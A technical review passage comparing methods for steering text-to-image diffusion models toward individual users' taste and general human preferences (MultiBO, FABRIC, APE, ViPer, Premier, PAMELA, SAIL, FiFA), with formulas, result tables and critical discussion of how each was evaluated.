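Rajagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that users wait between rounds but did not measure how long. If each image took five seconds, generating 200 images would take nearly 17 minutes, split into 50 waits. Reusing partly denoised images can't save much time, because the warp acts on the earliest steps.

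The targets were also existing images, which a person can look at again. A memory of a childhood street is vaguer and may change as the person looks at suggestions. MultiBO assumes that a person's satisfaction with an image stays the same throughout, so if the goal shifts in round 30, the first 29 answers still steer the search toward the old goal. The experiment therefore supports MultiBO for approaching a fixed target, but its value for memories and half-formed ideas remains untested.

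A warp can move, stretch or bend what is already in the picture, but it can't directly add a missing dog or a new colour. The later denoising steps may turn a small distortion into a larger change, though the user can't rely on this. Rajagopalan and colleagues say the restriction to warps is one reason some images remained far from their targets after 50 rounds. Another is that the four options sometimes looked equally good or bad, so the user's choice gave the program little information.

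The user's answers also apply to only one picture, because MultiBO learns which warps suit a particular prompt and initial noise. Each new picture needs a new set of answers. Methods that learn a person's lasting taste can reuse earlier answers, but general taste wouldn't be enough to determine where the lamp post stood.

### FABRIC: showing the model what the user liked

An earlier method also works through self-attention but needs far fewer rounds. von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues (2023), in *FABRIC*, feed the images a user liked and disliked back into the network. At each denoising step, the program adds noise to a liked image until it matches the noise level of the new one, passes it through the network and saves its keys and values. It then adds these to the keys and values of the new image:

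$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K;K_{\text{liked}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[V;V_{\text{liked}}]$$

The square brackets join the two lists, and $d$ is the length of each query. Every position in the new image can draw on the liked image as well as on the rest of the new image. Disliked images are instead used in the prediction made without the prompt. Classifier-free guidance pushes the image away from that prediction, and so away from what the user disliked.

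Von Rütte and colleagues tested three rounds of four images, with a program instead of a person marking one image as liked and one as disliked after each round. In one test, the program used an automatic preference score to choose the images for 1,000 prompts. In the other, it chose the images most and least similar to a target picture from an AI art website. By the second round, images were closer to the target than those from the same model without feedback, and using both likes and dislikes worked better than using likes alone. But the test used CLIP similarity both to choose the feedback and to measure the result, so it doesn't show that a person would have seen the improvement.

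FABRIC's images quickly became almost uniform because feedback of any kind greatly reduced their variety, which leaves a user little to choose from in later rounds. Randomly dropping 30% of the words in the prompt restored some variety but made the images worse overall. Von Rütte and colleagues also found it hard to move beyond what the model already produced for the prompt, since all the feedback came from its own images. MultiBO's warps can reach layouts the user has not yet seen, but MultiBO needs many more rounds to find them.

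### Asking questions to improve the prompt

A better prompt can supply the missing dog that a warp can't. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, present APE, a system that helps users who would recognise the right detail but didn't think to mention it. A language model lists features the prompt leaves open, such as lighting or artistic style, and estimates how likely the user is to want each option. The program then scores each possible question by

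$$\alpha_v\,H_v=-\alpha_v\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ for feature $v$, and $\alpha_v$ is the feature's importance to the final image. Four equally likely kinds of lighting give an $H_v$ of 2 bits. If one option has a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, $H_v$ is only 0.24 bits, and the question is hardly worth asking. The user sees an example picture for each option and clicks on one, and the language model adds the answer to the prompt.

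Wen and colleagues recruited 128 people to create images of their own ideas, such as a logo or a dream bedroom. Half used APE and half wrote prompts themselves, with up to 15 minutes each. APE users rated the match between the images and their intentions 19.8% higher, and the workload reported by the two groups did not differ significantly. APE users generated an average of 4.88 images before they were satisfied, compared with 8.06 for those who wrote their own prompts. But these counts exclude the example pictures, and APE users also answered an average of between ten and eleven questions each, 53% of which they found useful.

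Unlike MultiBO's targets, these goals existed only in the participants' minds. One participant didn't realise they cared about lighting until a question showed them the options. Discovering preferences this way helps the user, but it makes success harder to measure because the questions can change the goal as well as reveal it.

Other systems infer the prompt from clicks on whole images instead of asking questions. In Li and colleagues' APPO, a language model compares the prompts behind selected and rejected images. It keeps the selected prompts, edits the rejected ones to resemble them, and writes some new variations. But a person may choose one image for its composition and another for its colours, and the language model can't easily infer from the clicks what they liked about each.

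Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*, address this by counting features separately. Their system, HRFD, has a vision-language model label each image's style, composition, lighting and other features from a fixed list. It then calculates an odds ratio for each option:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{A\,D}{B\,C}$$

For warm lighting, $A$ and $B$ count the liked and disliked images that have it, and $C$ and $D$ count the liked and disliked images that don't. Each count starts at 1 to avoid division by zero. Suppose the user likes three of four images with warm lighting and one of four without it. The odds ratio is then $(4\times4)/(2\times2)=4$, so the system will use warm lighting more often in the next prompts, regardless of the composition of those images. The system settles broad features such as style before details such as texture.

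Fifteen people used both systems to reproduce ten target images each. They needed an average of 11.2 rounds with HRFD and 13.9 with APPO, out of a maximum of 15. HRFD's final images were also closer to the targets (CLIP similarity of 0.865 versus 0.831). Wang and colleagues generated the targets with the same image model that the participants were steering, so the model could produce every target. They also told participants not to change their preferences partway through. HRFD can't learn preferences about features outside its fixed list.

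## Learning one person's taste from a handful of images

A user's answers to MultiBO apply to one picture, but their taste should carry over to other pictures. A person who likes muted colours and visible brushstrokes in pictures of harbours probably likes them in portraits too, so a program that learned this could apply it to the person's future prompts. The prompt still has to take priority over the learned preference, since someone who likes snowy scenery may want a picture of a beach.

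A model can learn a person's taste only from that person's own judgements. When several people label the same hand, their majority verdict is more reliable than any one label because they are all answering the same question. But the right answer to a question of taste differs from person to person. Suppose 60% of people prefer green mountains to snowy ones. A million votes would measure that percentage very precisely, but a model that followed the majority would still draw the wrong mountains for the other 40%.

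### Green mountains and snowy mountains

Hiranaka and colleagues noticed this kind of difference when they tested HERO on images of mountains seen from a train window. The criteria for success didn't specify the type of scenery. One evaluator preferred green landscapes and another preferred snowy ones, and each trained a separate model. Given the new prompt "hiker watching beautiful mountains from the top of a hill", the first evaluator's model produced green hills and the second's produced snow.

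The evidence for this is a set of example images, with no count of how many had the preferred scenery. The two prompts also share the words "beautiful mountains", so the preference only had to carry over to a similar prompt. The example suggests that a preference can survive a change of prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show whether the new weights alone would be enough, because HERO again used its saved noise.

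Anyone who wants snow can also just type "snowy". Learning from judgements is more useful for tastes that people can't easily put into words.

### Comments on eight images

An earlier system, *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024), got round this by asking users to comment on as few as eight images and explain what they liked or disliked. A like or dislike alone can be hard to interpret. For example, someone who loves cool colours and hates pixel art can give only one verdict on pixel art in cool colours, but a comment can mention both preferences.

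A language model that also reads images turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "rough brushstrokes". ViPer then shifts the encoded prompt towards the liked attributes and away from the disliked ones:

$$\mathbf{p}=E(p)+\beta\,\big(E(V_{+})-E(V_{-})\big)$$

$E$ is Stable Diffusion's text encoder, $p$ is the prompt, and $V_{+}$ and $V_{-}$ are the two lists. The user can set the strength, $\beta$, with a slider. ViPer also applies the same difference as guidance during denoising. The image model needs no training.

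Twenty people tested ViPer on themselves. For each prompt, they ranked eight images, one of which ViPer had made for them. They put their own image first 86.1% of the time when the other seven were not personalised, and 65.4% of the time when the other seven were made for other participants. Guessing would give 12.5%. The second test is more informative because all eight images were personalised, so a general improvement in looks could not explain the result. It also shows how much tastes overlap, since people preferred an image made for someone else about a third of the time.

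### How Premier represents a user

People who use an image website already leave a record of the pictures they save or download, without the effort of writing comments. *Premier*, published in March 2026 by Wang, Wei and colleagues, learns from liked images alone. It represents each user by an embedding, a table of 30 by 1,024 numbers, and trains these embeddings together with a network that applies them to the image model FLUX.1-dev.

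FLUX.1-dev has a convenient place to apply them. In each of its blocks, a modulation vector $y$ rescales and shifts the features of the words and the image. The vector normally depends on the noise level and the prompt as a whole, and every word gets the same one. Premier changes it separately for each word:

$$y_i^{\,j}=y+\Delta_{\text{shared}}(e_u,p_i)+\Delta^{\,j}_{\text{distinct}}(e_u,p_i)$$

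Here $e_u$ is the user's embedding, $p_i$ is the $i$th token of the prompt (a word or part of a word), and $j$ is the block. Only the second correction varies between blocks. Both corrections come from small attention networks called preference adapters, which combine each token with the user's embedding. A taste for pastel colours can therefore affect "dress" differently from "night sky".

Training uses 40 to 80 liked images from each of 1,000 users. The program adds noise to a liked image, then trains the adapters and that user's embedding to help FLUX.1 recover the original from the noisy version and its caption. If the embedding contains something about the user's taste that the caption leaves out, FLUX.1 recovers the image more accurately.

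This alone didn't work well. The adapters learned what users liked in general and mostly ignored the embeddings, so everyone got similar pictures. Wang and colleagues added a second term, the dispersion loss, which penalises the adapters when different users' embeddings produce similar corrections:

$$L_{\text{disp}}=\log\sum_{u'}\exp\big(-\lVert\Delta(e_u)-\Delta(e_{u'})\rVert\big)$$

The sum is over the other users in the training batch, and the loss falls as users' corrections move apart. Without this term, Premier's main score fell from 0.689 to 0.450, not far above plain FLUX.1's 0.395. The term only separates the corrections, so how each user differs still has to be learned from the images they liked. When Wang and colleagues made the term for the shared correction ten times stronger, results got slightly worse.

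### Fitting a new user

A new user supplies eight liked images. Learning 30,720 numbers from eight pictures invites overfitting, so Premier keeps all the existing embeddings fixed and mixes them:

$$e_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k=1}^{1000}a_k\,e_k$$

The program adjusts only the coefficients $a_k$, one for each training user, until the mixture helps FLUX.1 recover the eight images. If the new user likes foggy watercolours, the coefficients may be large for a few training users who liked watercolours and a few who liked fog. Fitting the coefficients takes half an hour on one GPU, and each picture then takes about a second longer to generate than usual.

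A thousand coefficients are still a lot to fit from eight images, but they can only mix tastes that Premier has already learned. With fewer than eight images, mixing clearly beat training a new embedding from scratch. With more, training from scratch scored better on the main measure, although the pictures looked much the same.

The new user's eight images add to the 40,000 to 80,000 liked images that the training users supplied. When Wang and colleagues trained Premier on 100 users instead of 1,000, its score on 20 test users fell from 0.701 to 0.501. Premier thus lost about two thirds of its gain over plain FLUX.1, if the plain model scores about the same for these 20 users as for the full set of 50.

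### What Premier achieved

Wang and colleagues tested Premier on 50 users who were not in the training set. The main score comes from an automatic judge that Salehi and colleagues built for ViPer. The judge uses 20 images the user liked or disliked to estimate the probability that the user would like a new one. In the table, the win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge scored a method's image higher than plain FLUX.1's. The last column shows how well images match their prompts.

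| Method | Information about the user | Judge's score | Win rate | CLIP match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FLUX.1 | None | 0.395 | n/a | 0.309 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | A few liked and disliked images | 0.469 | 61.3% | 0.310 |
| DrUM | Eight liked images with captions | 0.479 | 57.3% | 0.307 |
| Bagel | One liked image | 0.508 | 70.3% | 0.311 |
| ViPer | Eight liked images with captions | 0.516 | 67.6% | 0.298 |
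| InstantStyle | One liked image | 0.628 | 77.7% | 0.299 |
| Premier | Eight liked images | 0.689 | 87.6% | 0.318 |
| Separate LoRA for each user | Eight liked images | 0.710 | 90.6% | 0.301 |

The users' own liked images scored 0.889. Premier beat all the published methods, but the comparison put some of them at a disadvantage. ViPer normally works from comments that explain a person's likes and dislikes. Here it received descriptions of the liked images from a captioning program that had no information on what the user liked about them.

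In the last row, a LoRA trained on the same eight images scored slightly higher on taste than Premier, without any data from other users. But it followed the prompt less closely. It drew two airplanes when asked for three, and its CLIP match was below that of plain FLUX.1, while Premier's was above it. Judging by these scores, the feedback from 1,000 other users did more to keep Premier's pictures faithful to the prompt than to bring them closer to the user's taste. Premier also needs less storage once there are more than about 170 users. Its shared adapters take up space, but each user adds only a 61-kilobyte embedding, compared with 10.7 megabytes for a LoRA.

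Forty human experts also compared Premier with the other published methods. They saw six images that a user had liked, then chose which of two new images better fitted both that user's taste and the prompt. They preferred Premier's images. However, because they were judging for someone else, they could see whether a new image resembled the six old ones but couldn't know whether the user would want it.

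### The simulated users behind the data

Some of Premier's users may have been simulated. Its data come from PrefBench, which Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PrefGen*. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate 50,153 people, each with a list of about fifty liked and disliked visual attributes. A program added some of these attributes to ordinary prompts, FLUX.1-dev generated the images, and the simulated person marked which ones fitted their profile. Mo and colleagues also prepared a separate set of real people's choices from Pick-a-Pic. Wang and colleagues say that Premier's data include real people, but they don't report how many of the 1,000 training users or 50 test users were real.

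Learning a simulated user's taste is easier than it looks. The liked images differ from ordinary ones because of words added to the prompt. Premier uses the same image model that made them, so it can do well by finding an embedding with the same effect as those words. A simulated user's taste can also be written as a fixed list of attributes, whereas a real person may like fog in one picture and find it dreary in the next.

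Premier's lead was much smaller on 20 users from PIP, a collection of image histories from more than 3,000 people. The judge gave Premier 0.720 and Bagel 0.715. Wang and colleagues note that one person's preferences in PIP are often varied, which would make them harder to represent with a single embedding. They also tested four "real-world" preferences, but these were the styles of entertainment franchises such as *Genshin Impact*, which are more uniform than most people's taste.

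### Fitting weights to a user's past choices

*Personalize at Test Time*, from October 2026, used only real people's choices to model taste. Bai and colleagues took 631 of the most active users in Pick-a-Pic and kept back 50 of each person's choices for testing. The remaining choices determined that person's weights $\lambda_u$ in the score

$$r_u(c,x)=\lambda_u^{\top}s(c,x),\qquad \lambda_u=G+b_u$$

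where $s(c,x)$ describes image $x$ for prompt $c$ by 50 numbers. $G$ holds the weights that people have in common and $b_u$ is the user's departure from them. A penalty keeps $b_u$ small unless the person's choices give good reason for a departure, so someone with few recorded choices gets nearly average taste.

If two numbers describe each image, one for strong colour and one for visible brushwork, one image of a castle might be (0.8, 0.1) and another (0.2, 0.6). For a user with weights (1, 0.5), the weighted sums are 0.85 and 0.50, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 59% chance of choosing the first image. For a user with weights (−0.5, 1), the sums are −0.30 and 0.50, and the chance falls to 31%. The image descriptions are the same for both users, so a model only has to learn the weights from each user's choices.

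That description also depended on a lot of other data. A vision-language model checked 50,000 images for 512 visual attributes, and a second network compressed the attributes into 50 numbers. About 36,000 of Pick-a-Pic's choices helped train the network that scores new images, and the choices of all 631 users then refined it.

Across all 631 users, the personal weights predicted about 77% of the held-out choices. They beat shared weights by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on how many choices a person had made, so most of what was predictable in people's choices was shared. Users also did not always give only a little feedback, since 390 of the 631 had at least 61 choices for training. Pick-a-Pic's users often judged several pairs for one prompt. If such pairs were divided between the training and held-out sets, some of the accuracy reflects what a person wanted from that prompt instead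 of lasting taste.

Bai and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 by adjusting the initial noise 30 times per picture, running all 30 denoising steps each time. The users never saw the resulting pictures. Instead, the language model GPT-5.5 judged them using a profile it had written from ten of each user's recorded choices, and it picked the steered image over the plain model's in 63.0% of comparisons. General quality scores hardly changed, so it is less likely that GPT-5.5 was simply picking better-looking images.

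### Fifteen ratings and two hundred raters

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings by some 200 people of 5,077 images from the recent models FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. Fifteen people rated each image on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". In Pick-a-Pic, most pairs have only one or two judges, so it's hard to tell whether choices differ because the judges have different tastes or because the pictures are different.

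A new user rates 15 images and gives details such as age and gender. The program averages the features of these images, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. It then finds the five training users with the most similar averages and blends their embeddings. Premier also represents a new user as a mixture of people it already has data on. The training data include 50,222 PAMELA ratings from 156 people and two older datasets with roughly a million ratings of artworks and photographs.

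With 15 ratings from a new user, the system correctly predicted which of two images that person had rated higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, a reward model for general taste, was correct 64.3% of the time with no information about the user. The two-point lead may be slightly overstated, because Maerten and colleagues reported results for different settings on the same test users. With only five ratings, their system did no better than HPSv3.

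The blended embedding may not have helped at all. Averaged over all three datasets, leaving out user identity raised accuracy from 70.6% to 71.9% for new users but lowered it from 73.1% to 71.2% for people in the training data. Maerten and colleagues suggest that without an embedding the system relied more on age, gender and similar details. Having hundreds of a person's own ratings evidently helped, but 15 were too few to find the right neighbours.

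The system steers by rewriting the prompt. A language model proposes 20 variations, FLUX.2 draws each one, and the best-scoring prompt becomes the starting point for the next round. This repeats for up to five rounds. One user's prompts drifted towards weathered concrete and misty forests, and another's towards low camera angles and vivid colours. Each pattern appeared in two separate runs, so the changes were not just random variation from the language model.

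| | Premier | Bai and colleagues | Maerten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new user provides | 8 liked images | Choices between pairs, from 11 to over 60 | 15 ratings and personal details |
| Other people's data | 40,000 to 80,000 liked images | About 36,000 choices, plus those of the 631 users | 50,222 ratings, plus two older datasets |
| What the program changes | Modulation inside the network | Initial noise | Prompt |
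| Work for each picture | About one extra second | 900 denoising steps with gradients | Up to 100 trial images |
| Correct predictions of choices | Not applicable | About 77% | 66.3% |
| Judges of the new pictures | Automatic judge and 40 experts | GPT-5.5 | Six of the original raters |

The two accuracies are not directly comparable because many of Maerten and colleagues' pairs were near-ties, in which a person had moved the slider only slightly further for one image than for the other. When they excluded these pairs, accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

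### How far people disagree

A shared ranking can predict many choices correctly because people agree about many pictures. To isolate personal taste, Maerten and colleagues looked at pairs of images that different people had ranked in opposite orders. A general reward model gives everyone the same answer, so it can do no better than chance on these pairs. The personalised system was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data, but only 55.2% of the time for new users, for whom it had fifteen ratings each.

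Some of this apparent disagreement is probably noise. A person who places two images at nearly the same point on the slider might reverse their order the next day, and no system could predict that.

Maerten and colleagues also had six people judge images made for them, without telling them how each image had been made. The researchers calculated Elo scores, as used in chess, from 7,650 comparisons. The six participants were in the training data and had rated hundreds of images, so the test doesn't show what could be achieved with 15 ratings.

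| Images | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the person judging | 1065 |
| Optimised for one of the other five | 1038 |
| Original prompt | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised for Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 |

On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 49 points means people chose the image made for them over the original about 57% of the time. The gap of 27 points over images made for someone else means they chose their own about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over the original therefore came from changes that also suited other people. Optimising for general taste did worse than leaving the prompt alone, with people preferring the original to HPSv3's version about 58% of the time. Maerten and colleagues describe the images that the general scorers rated highly as oversaturated and generic.

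### Who should judge a personal picture

The fairest test of personal taste is to show people images made for them beside images made for others, without saying which is which. Salehi et al. (ViPer) and Maerten et al. both included images made for others in their tests. People's preference for their own images was large in ViPer and small in Maerten et al., perhaps because ViPer's comments gave more information or because its participants had more distinctive tastes. The studies had only six and twenty participants, too few to establish the reason for the difference.

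Automatic judges are cheaper than human raters, but their scores can make personalisation look more successful than it is. Salehi and colleagues ran their judge on the same sets of images that their participants had ranked. When the alternatives were made for other people, the judge picked the image made for the participant 71.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the participants themselves. The judge was trained partly on simulated users and images that ViPer had made for them, so it may be better at recognising how ViPer represents a person's taste than at predicting what the person likes. The same judge produced the scores in Premier's main table.

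None of these studies followed its users over time, so they test whether a preference carries over to other pictures but not whether it lasts. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) builds its benchmark from users' accumulated reviews, posts and images, and scores new pictures partly on how well they match that history. But someone who saved forty foggy landscapes last year may no longer like them. To detect such changes, researchers would have to ask the same people a few months later whether they still prefer the pictures made for them.

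## SAIL: improving general image quality from a fraction of a large preference dataset

A service with many users can't always learn each person's taste, so its image model needs to produce pictures that most people like, whatever the prompt. SAIL (self-amplified iterative learning), which He and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a method for training such a model with 50,000 of the 851,293 preference pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. It fine-tunes a diffusion model on those pairs, has the model generate and rank new images, and then trains it on the rankings. The resulting model scored higher on three of four automatic scorers than a model trained with Diffusion-DPO on the full dataset, though sometimes only slightly.

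SAIL's full title includes the phrase "minimal human feedback". Its 50,000 pairs are about 6% of the dataset, but judging them at five seconds a pair would take about 69 hours. HERO used about a hundredth as many judgements for the blue rose.

### Why general taste needs more judgements

The judgements have to cover many different prompts, as in D3PO's test of prompt matching. Pick-a-Pic v2 has 58,960 prompts, averaging about 14 pairs each, so a method for learning general taste must rely on preferences that carry over between prompts, such as a liking for natural faces or clear composition.

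Each pair reveals little about such preferences. The two images usually differ in several ways at once, and the label doesn't record why one was chosen. People also disagree. If a user's choice matches the majority's preference 70% of the time, it provides only about 0.12 bits of information about that preference.

### Turning denoising error into a reward

SAIL needs a way to rank images without a separate reward model. The derivation of DPO provides one, because it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

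$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two images generated from the same prompt. The remainder, which researchers call the implicit reward, is the change in an image's probability since training began. If training on human preferences has made one image more probable and another less probable, the first gets the higher reward.

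As in Diffusion-DPO, denoising error has to stand in for these probabilities. SAIL adds noise $\epsilon$ to a finished image, then has both the trained network and the original one predict that noise. Each prediction implies a guess at the clean image. If the clean image follows a bell curve around that guess, its log probability falls in proportion to the squared error of the prediction. The log ratio then becomes a difference between two errors:

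$$r(x,c)\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise at level $t$, $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the original network's prediction and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the trained network's. Suppose the original network has an error of 0.110 on image A and 0.090 on image B, and the trained network has errors of 0.106 and 0.089. A ranks higher because its error fell by 0.004 and B's by only 0.001, even though both networks predict B more accurately. The errors vary with the noise, so SAIL averages the result over ten random draws of the noise and its level.

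The derivation has a gap like the one in D3PO's. In the version that He and colleagues use, the constant $Z$ depends on the noisy image as well as the prompt. The noisy images differ between A and B, so $Z$ can differ too, but He and colleagues treat it as equal for both. Experiments therefore have to show whether the ranking is useful.

### From human pairs to self-made pairs

SAIL first fine-tunes the model with Diffusion-DPO on the 50,000 human pairs, called the seed data. It then works in rounds, using 10,000 new prompts in the first round and 20,000 in each later one. For each prompt, the model generates eight images and ranks them by implicit reward, and SAIL keeps only the best and worst as a new training pair. It then fine-tunes the model again with Diffusion-DPO on these new pairs, mixed with some of the seed data, and uses the resulting model in the next round.

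As in D3PO, each round of training uses the latest model as the reference. Ranking has to use the original model instead, because if the reference were the model trained on the seed pairs, every image in the first round would get a reward of zero.

Two details of the data are unclear. He and colleagues give the ratio of human to generated pairs as 0.25, which suggests that about a fifth of the pairs in each round come from people. But in their algorithm, a value of 0.25 would make three quarters of the pairs human. Much of the later improvement could then come from training longer on the seed data, and the main results include no run that trained longer on the seed data alone. They also describe the seed as a random sample and the later prompts as new. Three rounds use 50,000 prompts, which would leave fewer than 9,000 of the dataset's prompts for the seed. A random sample of 50,000 pairs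 would probably cover many more, so some prompts may have appeared in both the seed and the later rounds.

SAIL needs fewer human labels but more computation. Three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 require generating 400,000 images, with 50 denoising steps each, in addition to training on them.

### How the model can amplify its own errors

SAIL gets no new information from people after the seed data. Training on its own pairs can still help, because it applies what the model has learned to new prompts and to the kind of images the model currently makes. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, so without these pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 would get no feedback on its own output.

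The model can reinforce its own ranking mistakes from one round to the next. If it wrongly learns from the seed pairs that stronger colours are always better, it will rank its most saturated images first and train itself to make more of them, so the next set of candidates will be even more saturated. Random errors should partly average out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias like this won't.

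Choosing extremes makes the problem worse. The top-scoring image out of eight ranks first partly because it is good and partly because error inflated its score. If the errors and the real differences in quality follow bell curves of equal width, about half of the apparent gap between the best and worst images is error. Even so, pairing the best with the worst worked better than pairing two random images from the eight. After one round, ImageReward rose from 0.072 to 0.114 with the extremes and to 0.106 with random pairs.

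The training loss is another risk. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out that Diffusion-DPO rewards a wider gap between the model's errors on the two images, even if the error on the preferred image rises. For example, if the error rises from 0.100 to 0.102 on the preferred image and from 0.100 to 0.110 on the rejected one, the loss improves although the model has become worse at predicting both. Because SAIL takes a new reference model in every round, this damage could add up.

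Mixing in seed data is SAIL's main protection. He and colleagues report that without it, images from different seeds became alike, and the model grew overconfident in its rankings, which became less accurate. The scores after the second round suggest a milder effect. PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 without seed data but rose to 20.95 with it. ImageReward still improved without seed data, from 0.114 to 0.156, compared with 0.173 for the full method. But automatic scores for single images don't measure variety across images, so they may understate the harm.

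### Results by round

He and colleagues ran three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two on SDXL, then generated images for 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts held out from training. HPSv2 is a preference scorer like PickScore and ImageReward, while the aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt.

| Model and method | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | None | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
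| SAIL, seed data only | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 50,000 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 50,000 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| SAIL, round 3 | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 851,293 | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| SPO | About 800,000 | 21.20 | 0.158 | 5.68 | 26.75 |
| **SDXL** | None | 22.13 | 0.689 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
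| SAIL, seed data only | 50,000 | 22.40 | 0.871 | 6.04 | 27.08 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 50,000 | 22.53 | 0.936 | 6.08 | 27.21 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 6.16 | 27.32 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 851,293 | 22.59 | 0.934 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
| MaPO | About 800,000 | 22.24 | 0.823 | 6.16 | 27.05 |

SPO uses a trained reward model to rank partly denoised latents at each step, and MaPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

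The seed data alone gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 40% of the PickScore gain that Diffusion-DPO got from seventeen times as many pairs, and gave SDXL nearly 60%. The first 50,000 pairs therefore raised PickScore much more per pair than the rest did. SAIL's own rounds increased both figures to just over 80%.

### Does SAIL beat methods with more data?

The table only partly supports He and colleagues' claim that SAIL consistently outperforms the best earlier methods. SAIL beat Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward, aesthetics and HPSv2 for both models, though by only 0.01 on aesthetics for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and scored lower on PickScore for both. PickScore was trained on the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users, so of the four metrics it is the closest to the preferences both methods were trained to match.

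SPO scored higher than SAIL on PickScore and aesthetics, lower on ImageReward and the same on HPSv2. On a larger set of HPSv2 prompts, SPO also scored higher for anime, concept art and paintings, while SAIL scored higher for photographs. These results are too mixed to justify "consistently", although SPO uses a reward model and SAIL does not.

Starting with more human data still helped. When He and colleagues applied two rounds of SAIL to the Diffusion-DPO model trained on the full dataset, its ImageReward score rose from 0.206 to 0.430 and its PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27. Two rounds from the small seed produced scores of only 0.173 and 20.95. The prompts for the later rounds came from a different source, so this isn't an exact comparison.

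The gains may also stop after a few rounds. On PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 prompts that test a wide range of abilities, a fourth round lowered ImageReward from 0.320 to 0.307 and left PickScore almost unchanged, while the other two scores rose slightly. On SDXL, PickScore dipped as early as the second round. These changes are small, and the results don't include margins of error.

SAIL's main experiments used four automatic scorers instead of human raters. All four are networks trained on human judgements, including about 137,000 comparisons for ImageReward and a dataset of about 798,000 choices for HPSv2. They can share biases, such as giving glossy images higher scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. A few hundred blind comparisons by people between SAIL and Diffusion-DPO would be more convincing than another automatic score.

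He and colleagues tested using the aesthetic predictor instead of the implicit reward to rank images in the first round. The aesthetic score rose to 5.53, compared with 5.46 for SAIL, but the HPSv2 score fell slightly below its level before the round. This shows the weakness of a narrow scorer, so a fairer comparison would use a general reward model trained on the same 50,000 pairs. That would show whether SAIL gains anything by doing without a separate reward model.

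### FiFA: choosing five thousand pairs from a large dataset

An earlier method trained on a tenth as many pairs as SAIL. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced FiFA, which selects 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and uses them for ordinary Diffusion-DPO. (This is a different group from the one behind D3PO.) FiFA gives each pair the score

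$$f=\big|r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)\big|+\alpha\,q(c)+\gamma\log\lVert c-c_{\text{near}}\rVert$$

The first term is the preference margin, the difference between the two images' PickScores. A small margin often means the images differ only in style, so another person might well choose the other one. In the second term, $q(c)$ is a language model's rating of the prompt, which is low for garbled or trivial prompts and zero for sexual content. The third term favours variety by measuring how far the prompt is from similar prompts in the dataset. Both weights, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, are 0.5. FiFA also limits how many pairs can come from one prompt, and the final 5,000 pairs cover about 2,000 prompts.

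| | Full dataset | FiFA |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 850,000 | 5,000 |
| GPU-hours, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.2 | 13.6 |
| GPU-hours, SDXL | 1,760.4 | 18.3 |
| PickScore, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.19 | 21.64 |
| PickScore, SDXL | 22.73 | 22.76 |
| Preferred by human raters, SDXL | 37.0% | 54.8% |

The figure of 1,760.4 GPU-hours is an estimate based on the first 20 training steps. In the human evaluation, three people compared the two SDXL models' images for each of 400 prompts. Their preference for FiFA is better evidence than the PickScore results, because FiFA used PickScore to choose its training data.

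The choice of pairs mattered more than the size of the set. Random subsets did worse than FiFA's, and pairs with small margins did worst. Selecting fewer than 5,000 pairs also hurt performance, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on too few prompts and images. Selecting more than 5,000 brought in pairs that were less informative.

Filtering also made the model less likely to produce harmful images. Yang and colleagues generated 200 images for each of three harmless prompts, such as "a woman standing", and labelled those with nudity or other harmful content. Training on the full dataset of real users' preferences increased the share of harmful images by at least 30% on every prompt, while FiFA reduced it below the original model's level.

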